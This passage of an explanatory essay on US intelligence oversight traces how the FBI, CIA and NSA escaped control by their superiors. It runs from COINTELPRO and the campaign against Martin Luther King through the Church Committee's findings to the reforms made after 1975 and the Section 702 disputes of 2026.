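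The FBI mentioned its Klan programme to the Attorney General and the White House only in passing. In September 1965, a year after the programme began, Hoover wrote to Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach and a White House aide about the Bureau's success in solving cases of racial violence. In one paragraph he added that the FBI was "seizing every opportunity to disrupt" the Klan, and gave the example of informing an insurance company about a kickback scheme. Katzenbach replied the next day and congratulated the FBI on its penetration of the Klan. The FBI took this as approval of the whole programme. Katzenbach later testified that he did not remember the exchange and had never heard the word COINTELPRO.

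In December 1967 his successor, Ramsey Clark, received a ten-page memorandum on the Klan that mentioned "provoking scandal" through informants. Clark told the Church Committee that he had either not read those words or not read them carefully. In 1969 Hoover wrote to Clark's successor, John Mitchell, about attempts to split the Klan, and again the files contain no reply.

These references let the FBI claim that it had kept its superiors informed. But the Church Committee pointed out that none of them mentioned a method that risked physical, emotional or economic harm. No Attorney General was clearly told what the programmes involved and asked to approve them.

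The head of the COINTELPRO unit was certain that FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover had briefed every president and Attorney General in person. He could not remember when, and the FBI could not produce a record of the briefings, although Hoover usually wrote a memo after such conversations. Former Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach doubted that the Bureau would have asked Attorneys General to approve methods they would have rejected.

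The FBI sometimes hid its role from the Justice Department even when the department was dealing with the consequences. In 1967 it sent Klan members a letter that appeared to come from a secret Klan disciplinary committee and said that their national leader, Robert Shelton, had been suspended. Shelton complained to the Post Office and to the FBI. The Bureau used his complaint as a pretext to ask postal officials what they intended to do, and learned that they had referred the matter to the Justice Department's Criminal Division. It told neither the Post Office nor the Justice Department that it had written the letter.

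Hoover treated any past approval as permanent, a habit Katzenbach described in his testimony, and this helps explain why the Communist Party programme lasted so long. Eisenhower's officials received a fairly full account of the programme, and Kennedy's appointees received a hint. The FBI apparently relied on those disclosures to continue it under Presidents Johnson and Nixon. Katzenbach objected that nobody could expect an incoming Cabinet officer to endorse every decision of a predecessor. In this case, Eisenhower's officials had not made a decision and had merely failed to object.

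### "Do Not File"

COINTELPRO left enough ordinary paperwork for investigators to count its actions, but the FBI was more careful with records of break-ins. A July 1966 memorandum by William Sullivan, which the Church Committee published among its hearing exhibits, describes the Bureau's "Do Not File" procedure. The head of a field office had to justify the break-in to an assistant director at headquarters, and Hoover or his deputy, Clyde Tolson, decided whether to approve it. The assistant director then kept the memorandum recording the approval in his office instead of sending it to the central files. The head of the field office kept a note of the approval in a safe until FBI inspectors had visited, and then destroyed it.

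Inspectors could therefore check that agents had permission, but an outsider searching the central files would find no trace of the break-in. The Church Committee said the procedure assured internal control "while frustrating external accountability".

### The campaign against Martin Luther King

The FBI filed much of its campaign against Martin Luther King as investigation rather than COINTELPRO, although it aimed to destroy his reputation. Secrecy explains less of the lack of civilian control here than in the five COINTELPRO programmes, because senior officials authorised part of the surveillance and received several warnings about how the FBI was using the results.

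In October 1963 Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King's home and on the New York and Atlanta offices of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the civil rights organisation King led. The FBI said it was concerned about communist influence on King. Kennedy's approval covered King's current address and any future address, which the FBI interpreted to include three hotel rooms and the homes of friends King stayed with. Kennedy had asked for an evaluation after 60 days, but the FBI did not send one and he did not complain. The Church Committee suggests that the assassination of his brother, President Kennedy, a month after the wiretapping began may explain this, at least for the first few months. Robert Kennedy continued to receive reports based on the wiretaps until he resigned in September 1964.

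The FBI also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms over nearly two years, partly to collect information about his private life so that he could be "completely discredited", in the words of an internal memorandum. Robert Kennedy was apparently never told. The FBI had no record of informing him, and his associates did not believe that anyone had. He did receive reports containing information from the microphones, and might have guessed the source, though the reports did not indicate it. The committee says he knew the FBI used microphones in national security cases without notifying the Justice Department, but this conflicts with Katzenbach's testimony, described in the previous section.

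After Katzenbach tightened the rules in March 1965, the FBI sent him three memoranda about microphones it had already installed to listen to King. The memoranda carry his initials. He accepted that the handwriting was his but could not recall seeing them, and there is no sign that he asked any questions.

Meanwhile, the FBI was offering its material on King to others. Officials outside the Bureau heard about this repeatedly in 1964:

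- Bill Moyers, an aide to President Johnson, learned that an FBI agent had twice offered to play an embarrassing tape to another aide, Walter Jenkins, who refused to listen. Moyers never asked why the FBI had it.
- Burke Marshall, head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, heard from a reporter that the FBI had offered him damaging information. When Marshall raised this with the Bureau, an official passed on a message from Hoover calling him a "damned liar".
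- In November the Washington bureau chief of a news publication told Katzenbach and Marshall that the FBI had offered to let one of his reporters hear some recordings. They informed President Johnson, who promised to contact Hoover. Neither man knew whether he did.
- Katzenbach heard of at least one more offer and confronted Cartha DeLoach, the FBI's liaison with the press, who denied making any.

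The only record of the November episode in FBI files is a memorandum by DeLoach, which says Moyers told him that the journalist was talking about it. So the White House had passed information to the FBI, but apparently about the journalist's conduct rather than the Bureau's.

On November 21, 1964, the FBI mailed tapes to King, according to the Church Committee's *Book III*. He was about to receive the Nobel Peace Prize. EBSCO describes the package as a threat to make the information public unless he committed suicide. King and Hoover met on December 1, but the FBI kept trying to discredit King until his death in 1968 and afterward.

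Katzenbach told the committee that everyone in the Justice Department who dealt with civil rights must have known how Hoover felt about King, but that he could not have anticipated Hoover's "extremes." This seems fair for the tapes mailed to King, but less convincing for the offers to reporters, which Katzenbach knew about at the time. In the first section's model, p was high enough for the FBI's superiors to catch it more than once, but s, the sanction it could expect, was close to zero. More information would not have helped much unless somebody had been willing to act on it.

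Some officials may have approved of leaking the material. According to an FBI memorandum of January 1964, Jenkins thought it would be a service to the country to give the press an unfavourable report on King confidentially. Jenkins denied suggesting this.

An Attorney General who asked a direct question could get a misleading answer. In May 1968, during Robert Kennedy's campaign for president, newspaper columnists revealed that he had authorised the King wiretap. Attorney General Ramsey Clark asked Hoover if he knew how the story had leaked. In a reply drafted in DeLoach's office, Hoover expressed "dismay" but did not indicate the likely source. Ten days earlier, DeLoach had recorded in a memorandum that a Justice Department official had admitted discussing the matter with one of the columnists.

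### The burglary at Media

On March 8, 1971, burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole its documents. Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO* identifies the burglars as the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI, which passed the files to news agencies. The burglary, a crime by private citizens, gave the program's targets evidence they had lacked for 15 years. They had been poorly placed to raise the alarm because they could not tell from an anonymous letter that the FBI had written it.

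Some of the papers that newspapers published were headed "COINTELPRO", a word unknown outside the Bureau. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, sought more documents about it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Justice Department released some in the autumn of 1973.

On April 27, 1971, seven weeks after the burglary, the FBI decided to close the programmes "for security reasons", and informed its field offices the next day. But it still allowed offices to recommend similar actions "in exceptional circumstances", under the heading of an individual case and with strict secrecy. The Church Committee learned of three such actions after the closure. It could not establish whether there had been others, because that would have meant searching more than 500,000 case files.

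## How the Church Committee divided the blame

Much of what the public knows about Hoover's methods and COINTELPRO comes from one Senate investigation. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had violated its charter by spying on antiwar activists for more than a decade. Congress was already suspicious because the Watergate hearings had revealed that the White House was directing intelligence agencies to do constitutionally doubtful domestic work. On January 27, 1975, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a select committee. The committee had six Democrats and five Republicans and could issue subpoenas, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, became chairman, and John Tower, a Texas Republican, became vice chairman.

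*Church Committee Created* describes immediate resistance from President Ford's administration. But Ford promised Church and Tower that the White House would cooperate, according to the Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The committee's staff saw internal records that no outsider had seen before. The domestic activities volume of the committee's final report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), calls the agencies' cooperation "generally good" after a slow start. The committee obtained about 110,000 pages of documents and questioned some 800 witnesses.

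The committee concluded that overseers need regular access to an agency's working documents, because briefings by senior officials "do not adequately describe the realities". The FBI's summary of the Blackstone Rangers letter, for example, left out the threat of violence. The committee also noted that its requests gave the Justice Department its first chance to see most of the FBI documents involved, although the department had formally been in charge of the Bureau.

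### The scale of the surveillance

The Church Committee counted the following:

| Agency | What it held or did | Period |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Over 500,000 domestic intelligence files at headquarters | 65,000 opened in 1972 alone |
| FBI | A list of at least 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency | At one point |
| CIA | Nearly 250,000 first-class letters opened and photographed | 1953–73 |
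| CIA | About 300,000 people indexed under Operation CHAOS | 1967–73 |
| NSA | Millions of private telegrams obtained from cable companies | 1947–75 |
| Army | Files on an estimated 100,000 Americans | Mid-1960s to 1971 |

These figures can't be added together, because one person could appear in several of them and an FBI file usually covered more than one person. Operation CHAOS was a CIA programme for gathering intelligence on American citizens, which was outside the agency's mandate. Besides the computer index, the CIA created separate files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups.

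This work produced little. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, studied the FBI's roughly 17,500 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974. It estimated that 1.3 percent led to a prosecution and conviction, and that about 2 percent gave the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that the study concentrated on individuals rather than groups. The committee also credited informants with helping to stop an ambush of police officers and a plot to dynamite two city blocks. Still, a superior who had asked what the investigations achieved would have had good reason to stop many of them.

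### Superiors who did not ask

The committee's finding on accountability has seven parts, and five of them are about the people who were supposed to be in charge.

The Church Committee first blamed the presidents for never defining the "subversive activities" they wanted the FBI to investigate. Without a definition, an investigation had no obvious stopping point. The FBI investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to find out whether it had Communist connections. A report from the first year found that the NAACP had a "strong tendency" to "steer clear of Communist activities", and nothing the FBI learned later contradicted it. Robert Jackson, Roosevelt's Attorney General, had warned in 1940 that subversion, unlike murder or larceny, had no definite standards, and that people in office tend to see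 it in anyone who wants to replace them.

Attorneys General often asked for intelligence without limiting how the agencies could get it. Even Ramsey Clark, who was stricter than most about wiretaps, did this. In 1967, after riots in several cities, he set up a unit to collect information from across the government on people who might play a role in civil disorders, "whether purposefully or not". The instructions covered people who might help prevent a riot as well as those who might start one. Clark's department issued no guidelines for the collection, and the FBI responded with a large programme of informants in black neighbourhoods.

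The committee also blamed presidents and their officials for requesting political intelligence. President Johnson, for example, asked the FBI to compare senators' statements on Vietnam with the Communist Party line. The committee argued that officials who made such requests could not credibly hold the FBI to a high ethical standard.

Some officials ignored warnings. Most of the committee's examples come from the campaign against Martin Luther King. In one, a reporter told the Justice Department that the FBI had offered to leak damaging information about King. Edwin Guthman, the department's press chief, asked the FBI's Cartha DeLoach about it. DeLoach denied any involvement, and the department did nothing more.

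Congress had never passed a law setting out when the FBI could open a domestic intelligence investigation. Many of its members wanted the FBI to do more. Fred Vinson, a former assistant attorney general, recalled that in 1967 the Justice Department was receiving about 50 letters a week from Congress demanding that it jail people like Stokely Carmichael, a black activist. Other members did not believe the complaints about the FBI. Senator Philip Hart, who sat on the committee, said his own family had told him for years that the FBI was doing this sort of thing, and he had assured them that they were wrong. So fire-alarm oversight failed partly because of secrecy, but also because members with the power to investigate, like Hart, did not believe the people who raised the alarm.

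### The CIA's mail opening

The sixth part of the finding is that the agencies themselves often ran programmes without authority, with too little authority, or against orders. The CIA's mail programme in New York is the clearest example of an agency stretching a limited approval.

In May 1954 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, and Richard Helms, then a senior official in its operations branch, briefed Postmaster General Arthur Summerfield. According to CIA memoranda, Summerfield approved photographing the outside of envelopes, and nobody mentioned opening them. Within about a year the CIA had made opening letters the focus of the project, but it never went back to Summerfield. (The committee's count of opened letters starts in 1953, so the CIA may already have been opening some when it briefed him.)

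Hoover treated a decision made under one president as valid under the next. The CIA instead stretched this approval from reading the outside of envelopes to opening them. The outside of an envelope shows who is writing to whom, but opening it without a warrant is a crime, as CIA officials knew. They therefore had an obvious reason not to ask again, since they would have been inviting a Cabinet officer either to stop the programme or to share responsibility for breaking the law.

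J. Edward Day, Postmaster General under President Kennedy, had a chance to learn about the CIA's mail-opening programme. When told that the CIA wanted to share a secret with him, Day replied, "I would rather not know anything about it." This suited both sides, at least in the short term, because the CIA kept its programme and Day could truthfully say that he had not approved it.

The CIA worried much more about exposure, or what its officials called "flap potential", than about the law. In 1965, while a Senate subcommittee under Edward Long of Missouri was investigating surveillance by federal agencies, the CIA considered suspending the programme until the inquiry ended. It carried on after the chief postal inspector said he thought the inquiry would "soon cool off". In 1968 the CIA intercepted a letter to Richard Nixon, then a presidential candidate. Two years later it misled him about the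 programme.

The programme ended in 1973. Howard Osborn, the CIA's director of security, testified that he thought it was illegal and that "in the Watergate climate" the agency had no business doing it. William Colby, another senior CIA official, agreed. The law had been the same for 20 years, so the change in political climate probably did more to end the programme than its illegality did.

### Two readings of the same record

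On one reading of this history, the agencies deceived their superiors, the main failure was agency autonomy, and elected leaders were among its victims. The CIA and NSA hid their interception programmes from Nixon. The Justice Department reviewed the FBI's Security Index, a list of supposedly dangerous people, but the FBI kept a separate Reserve Index of prominent people. In 1943 the FBI apparently ignored an Attorney General's order to stop classifying people as dangerous. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence work for ten years, testified that he never heard anyone there, including himself, ask whether a course of action was legal or moral.

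The other reading starts with what presidents did with the agencies. The Church Committee found that every administration from Roosevelt's to Nixon's had permitted, and sometimes encouraged, political intelligence:

- Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of people who had sent telegrams opposing his defence policy and supporting Charles Lindbergh, the aviator who campaigned to keep America out of the Second World War.
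- Truman received reports on unions' negotiating plans and on what journalists were planning to publish.
- Eisenhower received reports on the political and social contacts that Eleanor Roosevelt and Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas had with foreign officials.
- Kennedy's administration had the FBI wiretap a congressional staff member, three executive officials, a lobbyist and a Washington law firm.
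- Johnson received extensive reports on politics at the 1964 Democratic convention, which the FBI had gathered by electronic surveillance.
- Nixon authorised wiretaps that produced political and personal information, some of it about a Supreme Court justice.

Roosevelt's request is plainly political misuse. The Truman and Eisenhower examples are less clear, because the committee's summary says only that they received the reports. An FBI director who sends a president gossip nobody asked for is acting on his own initiative to make himself useful, and Hoover's usefulness to presidents helped protect him from Attorneys General. The same report could therefore serve both a president's political interests and the FBI's independence.

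It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agency was leading the president or following him. President Johnson had already said that Communists were important in the protests against the Vietnam War. The FBI then sent him reports that emphasised Communist efforts to influence the protesters and played down the fact that the vast majority were not under Communist control. These reports supported Johnson's view and gave the FBI a reason to continue its investigations.

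The committee blamed both the agencies and the officials who oversaw them. It described a "clear and sustained failure" by those responsible for controlling the agencies and an "equally clear" failure by the agencies to inform them. It called inexcusable both the agencies' concealment and the lack of oversight that had led agency heads to believe they could get away with it. The committee said that Presidents and Cabinet officers should have known about improper activities even if the agencies had failed to tell them.

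The committee admitted this was a demanding standard. It seems fair to apply it to Day, who turned down the information, and to the officials who heard repeatedly about the King tapes. It is harsher on Nixon over the mail opening, because the agency heads had given him a false answer in writing. He could have insisted on seeing the documents, but a president can't do that for every programme.

The committee also found that, with few exceptions, the activities it examined had been properly authorised inside the agency, and were rarely the work of junior staff acting on their own. It compared the FBI to a "smoothly functioning military structure", in which supervisors watched agents closely and almost everything was written down. As with COINTELPRO, the agents were under firm control, but the director was not.

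### The senators who disagreed

In his letter presenting the domestic volume, Church wrote that the members had "unanimously concluded" that the problems were not the product of any single administration, party or man. But Tower and Barry Goldwater, a Republican from Arizona, refused to sign the final report, according to *On the Separation of Church and State*, a hostile commentary on the committee's work. Six of the 11 members, including these two, added their own views to the domestic volume, as the contents list in the AARC Public Library's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* shows.

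In a separate statement quoted by the U.S. Senate Historical Office, Tower acknowledged "intelligence excesses" and accepted that Congress, the executive and the courts should all be more involved. But he worried that Congress might "unnecessarily" restrict the president's discretion in national security. According to the hostile commentary, he also complained that the majority had neglected its main task of weighing what intelligence the country needed. The same commentary accuses Church and his staff of leaking details that embarrassed friendly governments. Other critics dismissed the inquiry as a vehicle for Church's presidential campaign, which he announced in March 1976.

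Tower objected more to the remedy than to the history. The committee wanted laws that would bind both presidents and agencies. More presidential control would have been the natural solution if the agencies had mostly been deceiving presidents, but presidents had also asked for political intelligence, and more control could make that easier. The committee made 96 recommendations in its domestic volume and stated that neither the president nor any agency had an inherent constitutional power to break the law. Tower's worry about discretion has some force, because a rule that prevents a president from misusing an agency may also prevent him from using it quickly in an emergency. In response, the committee proposed to allow properly controlled investigations of terrorists and hostile foreign agents, but to stop the FBI from investigating people for their ideas and associations.

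### What happened when someone asked

The committee believed that concealment on this scale would have been impossible if senior officials and Congress had assigned responsibility clearly and insisted on reports and prior approval. A vague mandate is a particular problem for the model in the first section, because if nobody has said what the agency may not do, superiors can examine a programme and find no disobedience. The FBI could gain autonomy without defying anyone, as long as its orders stayed broad and nobody asked how it was carrying them out.

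The seventh part of the finding, already mentioned in the first section, is that abusive programmes often ended only after they were exposed. The Army, for example, began to restrict its files on civilian politics only in June 1970, after a magazine article by Christopher Pyle and other press reports had led two congressional committees to schedule hearings. The exceptions are the best evidence that questions from above could have worked. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general questioned the morality of MKULTRA, a programme that included giving people drugs without their knowledge. The agency froze the testing on unwitting subjects, although Helms argued for continuing it, and the committee found no sign that it ever resumed.

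James Schlesinger became director of the CIA in 1973. When he learned that the agency had been in contact with Howard Hunt, a member of the White House's "plumbers" unit, and that nobody had briefed him on it, he ordered the staff to report every questionable activity. They sent him almost 700 pages, which became known as the "Family Jewels", and as a result the CIA ended or limited several programmes, including CHAOS.

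Schlesinger had advantages that an Attorney General dealing with Hoover lacked. He ran the agency, he questioned the whole staff rather than one loyal deputy, and Watergate had made silence look risky. But even an agency's own head could get an incomplete answer. Donald Alexander, who took over the Internal Revenue Service the same year, asked about a unit that was collecting political intelligence on taxpayers. He later testified that his administrators did not make "full disclosure" at that first meeting. Alexander abolished the unit that August, after he learned what it did.

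## The controls created after 1975 and how well they have worked

James Schlesinger and Donald Alexander learned what their agencies were doing because they chose to ask. After the scandals of the mid-1970s, Congress and the executive branch set up rules and institutions that made such questions routine, so that control would depend less on who held office.

| Control | Date | Gap it addressed |
|---|---|---|
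| Reports on covert action | 1974, tightened in 1980 and 1991 | Presidents could deny knowing about CIA operations, and most of Congress never heard of them |
| Levi guidelines for the FBI | 1976 | Nobody had defined "subversive activities", so investigations had no stopping point |
| Permanent intelligence committees | Senate 1976, House 1977 | A few sympathetic members supervised the agencies informally |
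| Ten-year limit for FBI directors | 1976 | Hoover had stayed for 48 years |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and its court | 1978 | No judge approved national security wiretaps |
| Inspectors general | 1978, CIA 1989 | Internal inspectors answered only to the agency's own head |

### How the controls work

Rules issued by Edward Levi, President Ford's Attorney General, allowed the FBI to open a full domestic security investigation only if it had specific facts suggesting that a person or group was, or might be, using violence in breach of federal law, so unpopular opinions were no longer enough. But because these were departmental rules rather than a statute, later Attorneys General could loosen them, and they did so notably in 1983, 2002 and 2008. Since 2008, agents have been able to open an "assessment", the lowest level of inquiry, without specific facts suggesting wrongdoing.

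The 1974 Hughes-Ryan Act required the president to approve each covert CIA operation personally and report it to Congress, which made it harder to claim that the CIA had acted alone. In 1980 Congress told the agencies to keep the two new committees "fully and currently informed". President Reagan's officials ignored this when they sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. A Lebanese magazine revealed the sales in November 1986. In 1991 Congress responded by requiring presidents to approve covert operations in writing and in advance.

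The ten-year limit caps an FBI director's tenure, but a president can dismiss a director sooner. Bill Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993 and Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, each well before his term was up. Congress made an exception to the limit in 2011 to give Robert Mueller two more years. The power of dismissal makes another Hoover unlikely, but it also gives a president some leverage over a director who refuses an improper request.

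Under FISA, the government must generally show a court probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The standard is higher for Americans, who count as agents only if they are potentially involved in crimes such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism, according to Goitein's *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026). Under these rules, Robert Kennedy could not have approved the wiretaps on Martin Luther King by himself. However, the court usually hears only the government's side.

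Inspectors general audit and investigate an agency from inside, but report to Congress as well as to its head. They can see working documents, and the Church Committee thought such access essential.

FISA also binds the president, but this only helps if someone outside the executive learns of a violation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised a set of secret programmes known as Stellar Wind. They included the warrantless monitoring, mentioned in the first section, that The New York Times revealed in 2005. Goitein calls it a clear violation of FISA. When the FISA court balked at approving the collection, the government went to Congress, which loosened the law in 2007 and 2008. The NSA had obeyed the president throughout, but together they had escaped the control of Congress and the court.

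### The NSA's telephone records

Another part of Stellar Wind collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and durations but not what people said. From 2006 the FISA court authorised this collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the 2001 attacks, and renewed its orders roughly every 90 days. The orders allowed NSA analysts to search the records only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism.

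In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had broken this rule. Every day the agency had been comparing new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguard "has never functioned effectively" and for several months made the NSA ask the court for permission before most searches. This was police-patrol oversight, as described in the first section, and it worked, although rather late. The public did not know about the violation or the programme.

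At an open hearing on March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, knew from classified briefings that this was false. His staff had sent Clapper the question a day earlier and afterwards offered him a chance to correct his answer, but he did not.

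The Guardian revealed the programme on June 5, using a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. Clapper first told NBC that he had answered in the "least untruthful" manner he could. He then wrote to the committee that the answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had been thinking of a different programme. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first implies a deliberate choice and the second a mistake. Clapper faced no charges and stayed in office until January 2017. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act.

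In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported that it had found no case in which the records collected under Section 215 made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the collection, and in June Congress passed a law ending it that November.

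Presidents Bush and Obama had approved the programme, and the intelligence committees had received briefings on it, so this was not agency autonomy in the sense of acting behind the president's back. Clapper's answer was closer to autonomy, because it misled the public and any legislator who had not attended the briefings. In the first section's model, Wyden's chance of detecting the falsehood was close to 1, but classification kept him from doing much about it, and a leak was needed before it could lead to a sanction.

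### The CIA's search of Senate computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began an inquiry into the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its documents, eventually more than six million pages, at a site the agency controlled, but it agreed to give them a separate part of the computer network. The documents included drafts of an internal CIA review that supported some of the staff's criticisms. The CIA had not meant to share these drafts and suspected that the staff had obtained them improperly.

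In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders that agency personnel had searched the staff's part of the network. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, described the search on the Senate floor on March 11. Brennan publicly denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers, saying this was "beyond the scope of reason". By then a CIA lawyer had asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime.

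The CIA's own inspector general, David Buckley, settled most of the factual dispute. In a summary released on July 31, 2014, he found that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three technical staff) had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so. He also found that the technical staff had shown a "lack of candor" when questioned. Brennan apologised to Feinstein and the committee's vice chair. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone on either side, and in January 2015 a review board appointed by Brennan recommended no discipline. Brennan remained CIA director until January 2017.

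Nobody outside the CIA detected this breach. The agency disclosed it while pursuing its own complaint, and an inspector general with access to its staff and records then established what happened. HuffPost reported in 2015 that Brennan had consulted the White House chief of staff before the search, but there is no public evidence that President Obama approved it.

Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an agency acting against its overseers. The search was eventually discovered, but the agency could expect little punishment, as could the FBI when it offered journalists recordings of King. The search did not silence the committee, which finished its work and in December 2014 published a summary of more than 500 pages condemning the interrogation programme.

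### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The FISA court instead approves the general rules once a year. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to these targets, and the dispute over Section 702 is mostly about when an agency may search the database for a particular American.

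FBI agents broke the search rules on a large scale. Lawfare's *Intelligence Surveillance & Privacy* reports that the FISA court found the Bureau out of compliance with them in 2018. An April 2022 opinion, which the government released a year later, described searches for people arrested at racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. According to news reports, the opinion covered more than 278,000 improper searches. From 2018 to 2024 the law also required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations, and Goitein says it never complied.

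Justice Department lawyers found many of these breaches in routine audits and reported them to the court, which makes this another example of patrol oversight. No elected leader is known to have ordered the searches. The searches also differ from the abuses of Hoover's time, when agents mostly did what headquarters wanted. This time, many agents misunderstood or ignored the standard, and headquarters had built systems that made this easy.

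The FBI began to tighten its procedures in 2021. In April 2024 Congress wrote many of the changes into law and added others in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve a search for an American beforehand, and two audits follow it. Staff involved in a violation lose access to the raw data while the FBI reviews the case, according to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. It also gives the annual number of FBI searches for Americans:

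| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These are counts of search terms rather than people. One person may account for several, and if a batch of 50 terms includes one American, the FBI counts all 50. The figures also don't show how many searches broke the rules. The best source for that is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board's staff found that 98.5 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 complied. If that rate held for all 5,518 searches in the 2024 count, about 80 were improper, compared with hundreds of thousands a few years earlier.

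Officials also told the board's staff that agents were avoiding searches because of the paperwork, tiredness with audits and fear that a mistake would hurt their careers. The staff worried that the FBI could miss real threats as a result. In the model's terms, both p and s had risen enough to deter some lawful searches along with the unlawful ones. But searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

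### Searches that nobody counted

A more serious weakness of the compliance figures is what the FBI counted as a search. An agent could look up a foreign target, get thousands of messages, and filter them to show only those exchanged with one American. This gave the same results as searching that target's messages for the American. But the FBI did not count the filtering as a search for an American, so agents didn't need approval or a written justification, and nobody audited it. Goitein argues that the number of searches and the rate of violations are therefore unknown for the period when agents used this filter.

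The Justice Department shut that tool down, but the same problem arose again. In March 2026 the FISA court approved the Section 702 rules for another year and reportedly ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters. According to The New York Times, as relayed in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), the court reasoned that narrowing the results to one American turns a search for a foreigner into a search for an American. Citing press reports, the Brennan Center, the law and policy institute where Goitein works, says that the FBI had been using a second filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. The Justice Department planned to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026).

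The opinion remains secret, so the public can't tell how many Americans the filters affected. The law gave the government 180 days to release it. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the deadline passed on September 13. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion's release on November 24. In a separate case over records of Section 702 violations, a judge issued an order in March. Eddington (2026) complained in *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* that the Justice Department was still withholding them in April.

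The fall in recorded searches is still good evidence of better behaviour, because it was very large and the Justice Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. But the 98.5 percent figure covers only searches that the system recorded as searches for Americans.

### Why legislators have little reason to look

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that oversight is weak because members of Congress usually gain very little from doing it. Voters seldom choose a candidate for supervising the CIA well, and a member who does so behind closed doors can't easily claim credit. Time spent on farm subsidies or a local military base brings more votes and more help from interest groups. Zegart argues that Congress has also weakened its own intelligence committees to protect the power of other committees. Limits on how long members could serve on the intelligence committees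 made it hard for them to gain expertise, and separate appropriations committees kept control of most of the money. An agency that dislikes an intelligence committee's demands can seek allies on the appropriations committees, much as Hoover did with John Rooney.

The improvement under Section 702 is the best evidence against this. Congress passed detailed rules, the agencies changed their systems, and recorded violations fell. However, the number of FBI searches fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, before the new law, so the FBI's own reforms and pressure from the court must explain much of the improvement.

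An expiry date also gave Congress unusual leverage. Each renewal of Section 702 has included a new one, and Congress has generally used renewals to change the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. An agency normally benefits when legislators do nothing, but it needs them to act when its powers are about to expire, and even members with little interest in intelligence then have to take a position. Section 702 has also attracted organised critics on both left and right, which most secret programmes lack. It may therefore be an exception that fits Zegart's theory fairly well, because legislators had stronger incentives than usual.

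Congress still did not meet the critics' main demand, that agencies get a warrant before searching for Americans' communications. An amendment requiring one failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie. A federal court in New York has since held that the Constitution requires a warrant for some of these searches, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

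### The position in December 2026

The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026, and Congress extended it only to June 12. On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension as members left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 then lapsed for the first time. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the deadlock partly to a dispute over who should be acting intelligence director.

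Collection continued anyway because existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and companies must still comply with them. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, by the Brennan Center's calculation, the court's approval from March runs until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. The threat of expiry is real, but the delay weakens it as a punishment.

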